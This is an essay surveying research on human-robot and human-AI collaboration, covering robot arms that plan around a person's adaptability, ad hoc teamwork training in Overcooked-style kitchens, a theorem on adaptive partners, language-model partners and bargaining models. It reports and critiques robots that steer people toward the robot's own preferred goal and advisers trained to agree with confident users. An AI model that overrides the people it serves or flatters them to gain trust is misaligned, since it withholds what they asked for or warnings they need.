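| | Arm always goes to its own bottle | Arm plans with α | Arm always helps with the person's bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Best possible | In between | Lowest |
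| **People who ended on the arm's bottle** | Everyone | 9 of 16 on the last try, 12 of 16 at least once | 2 of 17 at least once |
| **Trust, out of 5** | Lowest | 3.94 | Highest, but not reliably above 3.94 |
| **Perceived collaboration, out of 5** | Lowest | 3.91 | Not reliably different from 3.91 |

Nearly all of the people who changed bottles said they did so because of the arm's behaviour. The planning arm therefore works as its designers intended, moving many people to its preferred goal without the loss of trust seen with the unyielding arm.

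The trust result is weaker than it looks. With 16 or 17 people per group, the study could miss even a fairly large drop in trust compared with the obedient arm. The researchers also told people in the planning and obedient groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The group with the unyielding arm got no such warning, and surprise may explain some of their distrust.

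### Who decides which goal is better?

Both experiments assume that the robot knows the better goal and may steer people towards it. In the arm experiment, "better" meant whichever bottle the person had not chosen. An arm that did exactly what people asked therefore got the worst performance score.

Designers have a reasonable case for letting robots lead sometimes. A robot may know that one bottle is too heavy to grip safely, or be less sure where that bottle is. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that robots with such information should be equal partners with their own reward, rather than assistants.

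But the arm may also be wrong about which bottle is better. Suppose it assigns probability q to its bottle being better, and a switch gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. A switch is then worth 2q − 1 on average, and the first probe is worthwhile only if 0.5 × (2q − 1) is more than 0.32, which requires q to be more than 0.82. In the actual plan, q is always 1, and nothing the person does can change that. When someone keeps pushing left, the arm lowers its estimate of α but still values the right-hand bottle at 11.

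Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a similar trade-off. They proved that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. They also examined how the robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what people care about, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Their result supports overriding people's orders only to give them what they want, not to let an arm pursue a reward of its own. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that machines make mistakes too, so people should sometimes refuse to accept their non-compliance.

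The designers reply that their robot yields to anyone who insists, because a robot that kept pushing would lose people's trust and they might stop using it. This answers the practical worry that people will reject a robot that steers them, but it doesn't show that the robot is entitled to steer, since people can trust a robot that is leading them to the wrong bottle.

The reply also depends on trust being useful later, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do the table task four times, resetting the robot's belief halfway through. People who trusted the robot more at the start, and were less sure of themselves, were more likely to adapt. Those who didn't adapt came to trust the robot more after it yielded to them, yet only 13% of them switched in the second half. Their increased confidence in their own ability probably cancelled out the effect of the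 extra trust.

Yielding also has to come early enough to make a difference. Mahmud and colleagues, whose robot follows once the person has become stubborn enough, simulated a course on which the robot and the person preferred different routes. The robot handed over the lead at step 42 to a fairly tolerant person and at step 66 to a more tolerant one. By then they had gone so far along the robot's route that the person also preferred to finish that way. On the robot's combined measure of distance and risk, the team's total was 22% lower than if the robot had followed the person throughout. Mahmud and colleagues count this as successful mutual adaptation, but a person who gets to lead only after the route has effectively been decided has done nearly all the adapting.

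### When success means giving people what they want

If success is measured by the person's own preference, the arm gains nothing by persuading them to switch. The bottle the person wants is worth more by definition, so the arm should fetch it whether α is 0 or 1. Probes are still useful, but only for finding out what the person wants.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that probes in this way. It steers people towards *critical decision points*, where different goals call for different next actions. To find them, the robot adds up how much the likely next actions differ between every pair of goals:

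$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D(\bar{\pi}_i, \bar{\pi}_j)$$

Here, s is the situation, π̄ᵢ is the mix of next actions expected from someone with goal i, and D measures how far apart two such mixes are. Pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so watching someone prepare it doesn't reveal which they are making, and D is 0. Once the batter is ready, someone making pancakes reaches for a pan, and someone making muffins reaches for a muffin tin. A robot that helps finish the batter early learns the person's goal sooner, and its help is useful either way.

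The planner weighs this information against progress on the task, because earlier methods that sought only information led the robot to take many wrong actions. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals, Ghose and colleagues' robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. The researchers also used the approach in hide-and-seek, where the robot learns the hider's plan to catch them. A robot can use knowledge of someone's goal to help them or to work against them, so designers still have to specify how the robot should use it.

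The same behaviour can also mean different things depending on whose goal counts. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), when a pedestrian unexpectedly turns towards a café, the robot guiding them concludes that they have a new destination and helps them get there. The planning arm, by contrast, can treat a change of direction as evidence that the person has adapted to it. A robot that combined the two approaches could steer someone to the right-hand bottle, notice them pushing right, and wrongly conclude that they had wanted that bottle all along.

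Many everyday cases fall between these two. Someone who reaches for a heavy bottle may want the table cleared without breaking anything, and a robot that can predict the bottle will slip has information that would help them do that. This is a good reason for the robot to tell the person, but a weaker reason to steer them silently, particularly since everyone switched in the version of the table experiment where the robot asked.

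### When people choose to lead

People care who leads, and not only because of the results. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a person and an AI agent caught moving targets for a shared score. One of the five agents ignored the person and maximized its own points. When targets were scarce, this agent produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons with other agents. When targets were plentiful, they chose it in 23%. Neither the person's score nor the agent's reliably predicted which agent people chose. They preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that didn't take targets they were already chasing.

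Being considerate lowered the team score only slightly. When targets were scarce, one of the more considerate agents came a close second on team score, and people chose it 65% of the time. A planner whose reward counts only points would still pick the top-scoring agent, even though it was unpopular.

Another option is to let the person set how the AI behaves. Participants in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) strongly preferred a partner whose settings they could adjust over one with hidden settings when both performed equally well.

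Whether someone wants to lead can also change from one minute to the next. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 chess players share each move with an AI teammate. On every turn, the player decided who would choose the type of piece and who would move it. Players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Some handed over the choice of piece when they faced too many options or were short of time, and took it back when they feared the AI would lose a valuable piece.

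The players were also testing the AI. One let it choose the piece to see whether it would notice that a piece was under threat. Moves after a change of role were on average about 29% worse on a standard measure of chess errors, but this doesn't show that changing roles caused the errors, since players may change roles when they are struggling. A model with one fixed α per person would miss most of this variation.

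*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) reverses the order of leading and following. Its robot has its own task but keeps open many ways of completing it, and adapts to whatever the person does. The robot asks for a specific change only when the person's choices keep blocking the task. The person leads by default, but the robot may finish later or less efficiently.

Language models also have to decide when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, put a model and a person in a maze with one character each, where either could reach the exit for the team. On each turn the model could move its own character or give the person the move, with or without a suggested direction. The three models that were good at mazes involved the person on 78% to 83% of first moves when the person was two steps closer to the exit, and almost never when the person had no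 advantage. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved people about as often whether or not doing so helped.

No model started by giving the person a completely free choice. That was sensible here, because the model saw the whole maze while the person saw only the area around their character. The human players were four of the researchers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how ordinary users would react to the suggestions.

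### Advisers that agree in order to be heard

The trust argument also applies to AI advisers, which leave the final decision to a person. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they follow it with probability r:

$$r = 1 - (\text{share of confident judgements that the adviser contradicts})$$

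If an adviser disagrees with 30% of someone's confident judgements, that person therefore follows it on only 70% of the questions where they need help. Suppose the person gets 60% of those harder questions right alone and the adviser gets 80%. Together they get 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. An adviser that never contradicted the person's confident judgements would raise this to 80%.

Amin and colleagues prove that a single model can't be the best at both agreeing with confident people and correcting unsure ones when the two jobs conflict. They train one model for each job and show the person the answer from the more confident model. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. Simulated people got 75.1% right with the pair of models, compared with 69.1% with a standard model and 70.9% with a single model trained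 to help the team.

The gain depends heavily on the assumption that confident people never change their minds. If that is true, contradicting them can't correct a mistake and only reduces their trust, so agreeing does no harm. But a real doctor who is confidently wrong about a dose might reconsider after a warning, and an adviser trained to agree would not give one. The pair of models also got 82.6% right on its own, so the simulated people did worse with its advice than if they had accepted every answer.

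## Training agents for partners who stay fixed and partners who adapt back

The robots that carry tables and fetch bottles plan with a short list of conventions and five possible values of α, all of which a designer chose in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a kitchen where two cooks can divide the chopping, carrying and serving in hundreds of ways. Researchers therefore let an agent learn by playing many thousands of games, and what it learns about partners depends on which partners it plays with.

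### The usual recipe

The simplest method is to train two agents together. Such pairs often get excellent scores, but they also develop habits that other partners don't understand. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) measured this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had learned together succeeded in every game with their own training partner but in under 19% of games with a new one. Agents from different pairs often failed together even when they had settled on the same recipe.

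The standard approach to ad hoc teamwork (cooperating with strangers without agreeing on a plan first) tries to avoid this by training the agent with varied partners. Researchers first train a population of partners from different random starting points so they develop different habits. *Fictitious co-play* adds copies saved partway through training, which play like less skilled partners. Other methods reward the population for variety, or reward particular partners for particular habits. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used 24 partners of this last kind in one of its populations.

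The researchers then freeze the population, so its members stop learning, and train one new agent with a randomly drawn partner in each game. Nobody tells the agent which partner it has, but it usually remembers some of the play so far and can use that to guess. Finally, they test it with partners they held back from training.

A frozen partner still reacts to the state of the kitchen, for instance by walking round someone who is in the way, but it doesn't change its habits to suit the agent. This allows the agent two shortcuts. It can ignore who its partner is and play in a way that works tolerably with everyone, or it can wait to see what the partner does and then follow. Waiting works very well with a cook who will start chopping onions whatever happens, but if the partner is also waiting, neither of them starts.

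### A game that no strategy can win

It would be convenient if a good enough learning method could handle any partner who adapts. No such method exists, as Loftin and Oliehoek proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022). In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same game round after round, for ever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Their opening example has these payoffs:

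| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two *grim-trigger* strategies, in which a single wrong move triggers a permanent punishment. A Bob who insists on 1 plays 1 as long as Alice does, and switches to 3 for good if she ever plays 2. A Bob who insists on 2 does the same with 1 and 2 swapped.

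Alice can earn 2 per round with either Bob if she knows which one she has. If she doesn't know, she has to guess on the first move, and a wrong guess leaves her with 1 per round for ever. Suppose she starts with action 1 with probability p. Her long-run average is then at best

- 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p with the Bob who insists on 1, and
- 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p with the Bob who insists on 2.

Raising p improves her result with one Bob and worsens it with the other, so her best guarantee is an average of 1.5 with either Bob, at p = ½. She learns which Bob she has right after she moves, too late to use the information.

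Few people would hold a grudge forever over one move, but Loftin and Oliehoek argue that a milder version is realistic, because a partner might retreat to a safe option when the other side doesn't behave as expected at first. For example, someone who sees a robot drop a glass may never hand it another.

### Why forgiving partners don't solve the problem

An obvious fix is to assume that Bob forgives early mistakes. Forgiveness can be defined in two ways, and whether Alice can learn depends on which definition we use.

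Bob's strategy is *flexible* if Alice can always test an action in a reasonable time. Whatever has happened before, she can play action e for s rounds, and her average payoff will be close to the long-run value μ_e of that action:

$$\text{expected gap between } \bar{g}_s \text{ and } \mu_e \;\le\; \frac{c}{s^{r}}$$

Here, ḡ_s is Alice's average payoff over those s rounds. The constants c and r (with r above ¼) must be the same for every history, meaning everything the two have played so far. So if 100 rounds are enough for a fair test at the start, they are still enough after a million rounds. Earlier researchers had shown that Alice can learn to do as well as the best fixed action against any Bob of this kind.

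Bob's strategy is *open-ended* if each action has the same long-run value after any history, with no limit on how long that value takes to show.

"Flexible" is a technical term here and has little to do with willingness to change. A rigid partner (α = 0) who plays action 1 in every round is flexible by this definition, because one round is enough to show what each of Alice's actions will always earn. Many partners who adapt readily are not flexible. In *fictitious play*, for example, Bob counts how often Alice has used each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. If Alice has played 1 for 1,000 rounds and then switches to 2, Bob still expects 1, so she earns nothing for about another 1,000 rounds and 2 per round after that. After a million rounds of action 1, the same test would take about a million rounds. Bob is open-ended because he always adapts eventually, but he isn't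 flexible because no fixed length of test is always long enough.

The theorem says that open-endedness is too weak. In some games with N actions, where N is at least 3, every learning method has some open-ended Bob with whom Alice earns less, in the long run, than she would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start. With payoffs between 0 and 1, she falls short by at least about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

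which is 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof uses a game in which the score is 1 when Alice and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any learning method must either eventually settle on one action or keep trying different ones forever, and Bob can exploit either behavior.

Suppose Alice's method settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly made her choice. From then on, he copies her whenever she has just played the action she was least likely to choose, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice sticks to her choice and matches him only 1 time in N, although the action Bob copies would have given her a reward of nearly 1 per round.

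Suppose her method never stops exploring. Each time she starts a new action, Bob works out how long she will probably stay with it and plays at random until that time has passed. If she stayed longer, he would join her and she would earn 1 per round from then on, but she nearly always switches before then. Other methods might either settle or explore forever, depending on chance. Against these, at least one of the two Bobs does well enough to give the bound above.

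These Bobs are built to defeat Alice's method using complete knowledge of it, and nobody is likely to work with such a person. When chance determines whether Alice's method ever settles, the Bob in the proof may even be impossible to program, and it is an open question whether a programmable Bob could defeat the method. The theorem is therefore compatible with agents that work well with most people, but it rules out a guarantee that covers everyone, so designers have to assume something about how partners adapt.

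Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two assumptions. The first is that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. If Bob is sure that Alice will always play 1, the grim trigger earns him no more than always playing 1 and is more complicated, so a sensible Bob wouldn't use it. The second is that people reason about their partners at different levels. People at level 0 don't adapt at all, people at level 1 adapt to level 0, and each higher level responds to those below it. They left it to later work to prove that either assumption is enough.

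### Training level by level

Biswas and colleagues turned the idea of levels into a training method. In their kitchen, a counter separates two cooks, who can make three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make one alone. They have 40 steps to deliver a salad, and they can't talk. Each pair plays five games in a row, which gives the cooks time to learn about each other.

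- **Level 0** consists of three hand-written cooks. Each makes only one salad, by the shortest route, and pays no attention to what its partner wants.
- **Level 1** agents train with all three of those cooks, so they have to learn to recognise which salad the other cook is making and help with it.
- **Level 2** is the agent that will meet people. It trains with ten level-1 agents. These have stopped learning, but what they learned was how to respond to another cook, so they adapt to the new agent as it plays.

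Training one level at a time is meant to prevent private signals, since two agents can only invent a signal together if both are still learning. Biswas and colleagues prove that no private signals can arise if the hand-written cooks use none and every later agent does as well as possible with all of its partners. Real agents fall short of that, so the proof is only a guide, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Agents trained level by level succeeded 5 to 28 percentage points less often with new partners than with their training partners, while the success rate of agents that had learned together fell by 81 points.

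The researchers applied the method to their own agent and to five existing designs, which differ mainly in how they keep track of the partner. They then tested each one with level-1 partners it had never met:

| Design | How it keeps track of the partner | Success after training with fixed cooks | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Extra reward for identifying which training partner it has | 56% | 83% |
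| Generalist | Memory of earlier play only | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does; forgets after each game | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | The same, but remembers earlier games | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summary of the previous game only | 44% | 68% |
| Biswas and colleagues' own | Summary of all play so far | 63% | 82% |

The existing designs succeeded in about 95% of games with the fixed cooks but failed in roughly half of their games with partners who adapted. Testing them only with the fixed cooks would therefore have made them look like nearly perfect teammates. Every design improved after training with adaptive partners, and the gain was statistically reliable across partners for four of the six.

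The test favours the new method because the unfamiliar partners were trained with the same procedure as the training partners, from different random starting points. Both groups of partners therefore adapt in much the same way. The table shows that agents can learn to handle this type of adaptive partner, but not how well they would handle other types.

A second game gave similar results. Two players had to stand next to the same piece of fruit and pick it up at the same moment, with three kinds of fruit to choose from. With adaptive partners, the agent trained level by level succeeded 86% of the time, while agents trained with fixed partners succeeded 38% to 58% of the time. With fixed partners, it succeeded 94% of the time, as often as the agents trained with them, so learning to work with adaptive partners had not made it worse with fixed ones.

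### Waiting, leading and probing

With a fixed cook, the best plan is to wait and see which salad the cook is making. Level-1 agents committed to a salad after the fixed cook did in 85.5% of games, typically five steps later. Agents trained only with fixed cooks tend to learn this habit too. The failures came when Biswas and colleagues paired them with level-1 partners, because both sides often waited until time ran out.

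The level-2 agent, which had trained with partners who wait, learned to commit first. It did so in about 80% of games, compared with 23% to 46% for the existing designs trained with fixed cooks. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time. Among games in which something was put on the plate, success did not reliably depend on who had committed first (89% when the agent led, 83% when it followed). Leading therefore probably helps because it gets the pair started at all.

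This division of labour leaves most of the adapting to the partner. That is harmless here, since all three salads earn the same reward and a simulated cook has no preference among them. A person who cared about the recipe would usually get the agent's choice unless they insisted early.

In a harder kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent couldn't lead a partner into making one of the others. The agent learned to probe by picking up one ingredient, holding it, and waiting to see what the partner did. Partners picked up an ingredient after a median of 12 steps if they could use what the agent was holding, and after 29 if they couldn't. The agent almost never put its own ingredient on the plate, a step it couldn't undo, before the partner had handled a suitable one.

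It succeeded in 77% of these games, compared with 28% to 41% for the existing designs. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table, because the existing designs had trained only with fixed cooks and had no level-by-level training in this kitchen. The gap may come from the training, the design or both, though the results with equally able partners point to the training.

Probing was also less effective than it appears from the 77%. The agent's first ingredient was suitable in 87% of games, compared with a third for blind guessing, presumably because the agent remembered the partner from earlier games. When the first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. It succeeded in only 21% of the games where it made that switch, or about 13% of all games that began with an unsuitable ingredient. Most of the success came from already knowing the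 partner, so someone who uses such a system once would benefit much less than someone who uses it every day.

Sriraman and colleagues' *ConventionPlay* also trains an agent with partners of limited ability, and the agent shows similar probing, leading and following. Their final agent trains with a mix of fixed and adaptive partners, which seems sensible for a system that will meet both.

### A test with 25 people

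Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play the three-salad game with their new agent and with PACE, the strongest of the five existing designs when trained with fixed cooks. The pairs delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five games of a round, results improved with the new agent and stayed flat with PACE. People felt less rushed with the new agent and rated it more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for PACE).

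This is better evidence than the simulations, because nobody designed these partners to suit the method. But the study is small, and its participants had good reasons to be flexible. They earned a bonus only for rounds in which all five games succeeded, and no salad was worth more than another, so someone who didn't care which salad they made would lose nothing by following the agent. The study can't show how the agent treats a person who wants a particular salad, or who keeps making the same one out of habit.

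### Fixed partners can still be difficult

The agents that reached a 95% success rate with fixed cooks had trained with those same three cooks, so the result doesn't show that researchers have solved the easier problem. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with fixed partners they hadn't met before. The agents were *in-context* learners, which read the record of play so far and are supposed to improve from it without further training. They were small networks trained on game records, not chatbots. The training data came from games with 80 trained partners. The test used four kinds of hand-written partners, which the researchers kept fixed so that any improvement had to come from the agent.

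The agents' scores stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. In familiar kitchens, two leading methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent that pressed buttons at random also averaged 7.4. Larger networks, longer memories and a direct view of the partner's actions made little difference.

One kind of partner could do the whole job alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, it scored 40 with either trained agent and between 35 and 40 with the random one, so a good team score there isn't evidence that the agent helped. With the partner that needed the most help, in the kitchen where the agents did worst, the trained agents did worse than the random one. They scored −18 and −23 because they delivered wrong dishes, while the random agent scored 0.

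*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to train an agent for unfamiliar partners. Ordinary training tends to leave an agent with one preferred action in each situation, even where several are equally good. A footballer with the ball, for example, might pass left, pass right or shoot, depending on the teammates. The *PADiff* agent can keep several good options open because it chooses actions by *diffusion*, starting from a random action and refining it in steps. It also learns to predict the team's future score and what its teammates are aiming for. Chan and colleagues report an average gain of about 35% over earlier methods in three games. They describe the agent as suited to teammates who change, but they tested it only with saved copies of trained teammates that no longer learned, not with people.

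### Partners who want something else

Almost all of these tests give both sides the same reward, so a partner who doesn't follow must have misunderstood or be unable to. Taylor-Davies and colleagues let the rewards differ. In one of their games, two players move around a grid. A player gets 1 for going to a corner they want, but only if the other player goes there too. A player who goes to the centre alone gets 0.2. The agent should therefore meet its partner at a corner they both want, or settle for the centre if there isn't one.

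An agent can err by waiting in a corner for a partner who will never come, or by taking the small reward in the centre when a willing partner was available. A standard learning method chose the centre less than 30% of the time when no corner was shared. Taylor-Davies and colleagues train two skills separately. The agent first learns how to reach each goal by imitating recorded players, then learns which goal to choose by trial and error. In a harder game of collecting fruit, this agent pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. It did so partly by being cautious, and it passed up shared goals slightly more often than the older methods did.

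In these games, the agent also sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants. When the researchers removed the signal in the fruit game, a version that had learned to predict its partner's actions earned more than twice as much as one that hadn't. A real user may give no such signal, and training on shared rewards gives a system no reason to look for one.

### Several machines and one stranger

A team may also include several trained agents. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and win if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time. A single trained agent playing with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does. Two trained agents playing with one stranger also win at most 4/9 of the time if both use the same rule. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses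 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

The stranger does not adapt in any of these cases. When a team contains more than one machine, the machines can be trained to share the adapting so that a rigid partner doesn't have to change. Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulated games, including StarCraft II, with teammates trained by other algorithms.

### Language models as partners

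Language models have general knowledge and can often explain themselves, so they might not need special training. Biswas and colleagues put GPT-6.1 in the same kitchens. It received a written description of the scene and a summary of earlier games, then chose from actions such as picking up an ingredient or waiting.

| Partner | GPT-6.1, no special training | Agent trained level by level |
|---|---|---|
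| Adaptive, can make every salad | 89% | 82% |
| Adaptive, can make two of six salads | 33% | 77% |

With fixed cooks, GPT-6.1 succeeded every time in both kitchens. It also did well with adaptive partners who could follow any choice it made. With partners of limited ability, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth, so it was learning about them, but slowly. It seems to lead well only when its partners can adapt to whatever it chooses.

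Two language models that are each competent alone can also do badly together. Davidson and colleagues found that nearly all of 32 models did worse at mazes with a copy of themselves than alone. They also paired models of different strength and scored each pair by how much of the shortest route it completed. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The stronger model typically opened by setting a coordinate system and giving the location of the start. If the weaker model opened more vaguely, the stronger one partly copied its style and stopped trying to establish the whole map.

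Adapting to a partner made results worse here because the partner's convention was poor. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, even when o3 then left the conversation. Bringing o3 in later helped less because the poor convention was already established. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The same thing could easily happen with people, who usually write the first message to a chatbot. A model that copies the style of a vague opening may be less useful to someone who doesn't know what information the model needs.

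### Which partners the tests include

| Study | Simulated partners in the test | People |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Fixed cooks; adaptive partners, some able to make only two of six salads | 25, of whom 6 had never played Overcooked |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 12 agents with varied preferences and skill; in one test, a change of partner halfway through | 119 |
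| Jing and colleagues | Fixed partners of four kinds, from nearly helpless to self-sufficient | None |
| Chan and colleagues | 12 saved copies of trained teammates | None |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Partners with the same, overlapping or different goals | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Varying numbers of teammates trained by other algorithms | None |
| Davidson and colleagues | Other language models, which can adapt through conversation | None |

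The only identified beginners are the six newcomers in Biswas and colleagues' study, who played a practice game and two practice rounds before the test began. The published results don't separate them from the other 19 participants, and six people would be too few to show much. The study with 119 people also reports its results for everyone together.

Simulated beginners are a poor substitute for real ones, because there is little reason to expect a half-trained network to make the same mistakes as a person in their first hour. Adding weak partners to the training population can also make the agent worse. In one kitchen where each cook had strictly separate jobs, the agent from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* scored lower than a simpler agent trained with the same population, for example 57 compared with 79. According to the paper, this is probably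 because weak partners seldom finish a dish, so the agent earns little reward to learn from. The training method made this worse by choosing those partners more often.

None of these studies reports results for disabled people. Biswas and colleagues asked participants for their age, education and gaming experience. Their partners of limited ability come closest to representing disabled people, but each partner either makes a given salad at full speed or can't make it at all. A person with a tremor might be able to make all six salads but need two minutes for each, and every game in the version that people played ended after 40 seconds.

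## Why yielding to rigid partners rewards rigidity

People who refuse to adapt to a robot that yields learn that refusing works, which gives them a new reason to refuse the next time they meet it.

### What people learned from a robot that gave in

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people repeat the table task. Although the people who held out in the first half came to trust the robot more, only 13% of them (about three of 23) switched in the second half. The 47% who had adopted the robot's way in the first half all kept to it.

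In the study with 58 people, participants did the table task and then met the robot in a corridor. Of those who had held out at the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had adapted adapted again. One person who held out said the robot had switched in the last task and "I thought it would this time too".

Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the people who held out at the table had learned to expect the robot to yield, while those who adapted had never found out that it would. In the corridor, 21% of the people who had seen the robot yield switched sides, compared with 50% of those who had adapted at the table. In a separate study, 48% of people who met the robot for the first time in the corridor switched. If stubbornness were a fixed trait that explained the gap, the people who had adapted at the table should have been more willing to switch than these newcomers, but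 the two rates were almost the same.

This evidence is weak because it compares two small samples. Across both groups, about 38% of people switched in the corridor after doing the table task, and the difference between that and 48% could be due to chance. A better experiment would randomize whether the robot yields at the table, then observe what people do in the corridor.

The weak link between the two tasks (about 12% of the variation) suggests that α is not a stable trait. Nikolaidis and colleagues think it may fall as people come to believe that the robot will adapt, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the robot is estimating something that its own policy changes. Its planner treats each person's α as fixed, so it can't account for the possibility that yielding now will make that person less flexible later.

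### Taking advantage of polite machines

Some drivers have learned the same lesson about self-driving cars. *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* (InsideEVs) quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis at stop signs when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. In *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (*Wall Street Journal*, late 2025), Waymo said it had been making its cars "confidently assertive". A manager said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company couldn't have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change.

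Waymo didn't blame drivers who push in, but its remedy affects everyone on the road, including people who never took advantage of a car's caution. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it.

Experiments with money at stake show a similar willingness to exploit machines. *The art of compensation* describes a review of more than 90 studies in which people generally acted more selfishly with computer players than with other people and tried to exploit the machines. This tendency varies by country, however. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. In one of its games, the first player can stop at 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves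 with nothing for the other. In this game and a second one, Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. Americans also felt bad about exploiting people but not about exploiting machines.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give in

Economists have worked out how much a bargainer gains by appearing rigid. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) imagine two people dividing something worth 1. Most people are ordinary bargainers, who want a large share soon. A few are obstinate and always demand the same share and accept nothing less. Neither person knows which kind the other is.

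An ordinary bargainer can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and sticking to it. Any other offer would reveal that they are ordinary. Abreu and Gul prove that, when offers can follow each other quickly, a bargainer revealed as ordinary concedes almost at once to an opponent who may still be obstinate. The imitator's only real decision is therefore when to concede.

Suppose Carla and Dan each demand 0.6. One of them will have to settle for 0.4. Both are impatient, with a discount rate of 0.1, so a share loses about 10% of its value for each unit of time they wait. Carla is willing to wait only if Dan is likely enough to concede. For each unit of time, waiting costs her 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, because she puts off taking the 0.4. If Dan concedes, she gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The two balance when Dan concedes at a rate of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. In general, writing r for the discount rate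 and a for the demand,

$$\lambda_{\text{Dan}} = \frac{r_{\text{Carla}}\,(1 - a_{\text{Dan}})}{a_{\text{Carla}} - (1 - a_{\text{Dan}})}$$

Dan's concession rate is Carla's discount rate times what she gets by conceding, divided by what she gains if Dan concedes instead, which comes to 0.2. If Dan conceded any faster, Carla would wait for him, and if he conceded any more slowly, she would give up. The same calculation for Carla also gives a rate of 0.2.

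Because obstinate people never concede, each one looks more obstinate the longer they hold out. Someone who starts with a probability z of being obstinate, and would otherwise concede at rate λ, looks certain to be obstinate after a time

$$T = \frac{-\ln z}{\lambda}$$

Suppose that people in Carla's position are obstinate 10% of the time and people in Dan's position 1% of the time. Then T is 11.5 for Carla and 23.0 for Dan. But in equilibrium they have to reach certainty at the same time. If Carla reached it first, an ordinary Dan would give in at that moment, and an ordinary Carla who expected this would stop conceding shortly before. That would break the balance that kept both of them waiting.

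Dan therefore has to make up the difference at the very start. He concedes at once with probability 0.9. If he doesn't, the chance that he is obstinate jumps from 1% to 0.01 / 0.1 = 10%, the same as Carla's. (The 0.9 averages over all Dans, including the obstinate ones, so an ordinary Dan concedes at once about 91% of the time.)

An ordinary Carla can then expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and an ordinary Dan 0.40. They have the same demands and patience, so the whole difference comes from how likely each is thought to be obstinate. If both had a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither would concede at once and each would expect only 0.40, so a fifth of the total would be lost to delay.

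An AI system that everyone knows will yield eventually is like Dan when his chance of being obstinate is close to zero. In this model, it should give in immediately to anyone who might be rigid, so ordinary people should act as if they might be rigid.

The model also predicts a worse outcome for people who can't change but look as though they could. An obstinate Carla gets her share at once nine times out of ten, but an obstinate Dan has to wait, because people like him usually turn out to be flexible. When Carla does concede, it takes 3.7 units of time on average, and one time in ten she is obstinate too and they never agree.

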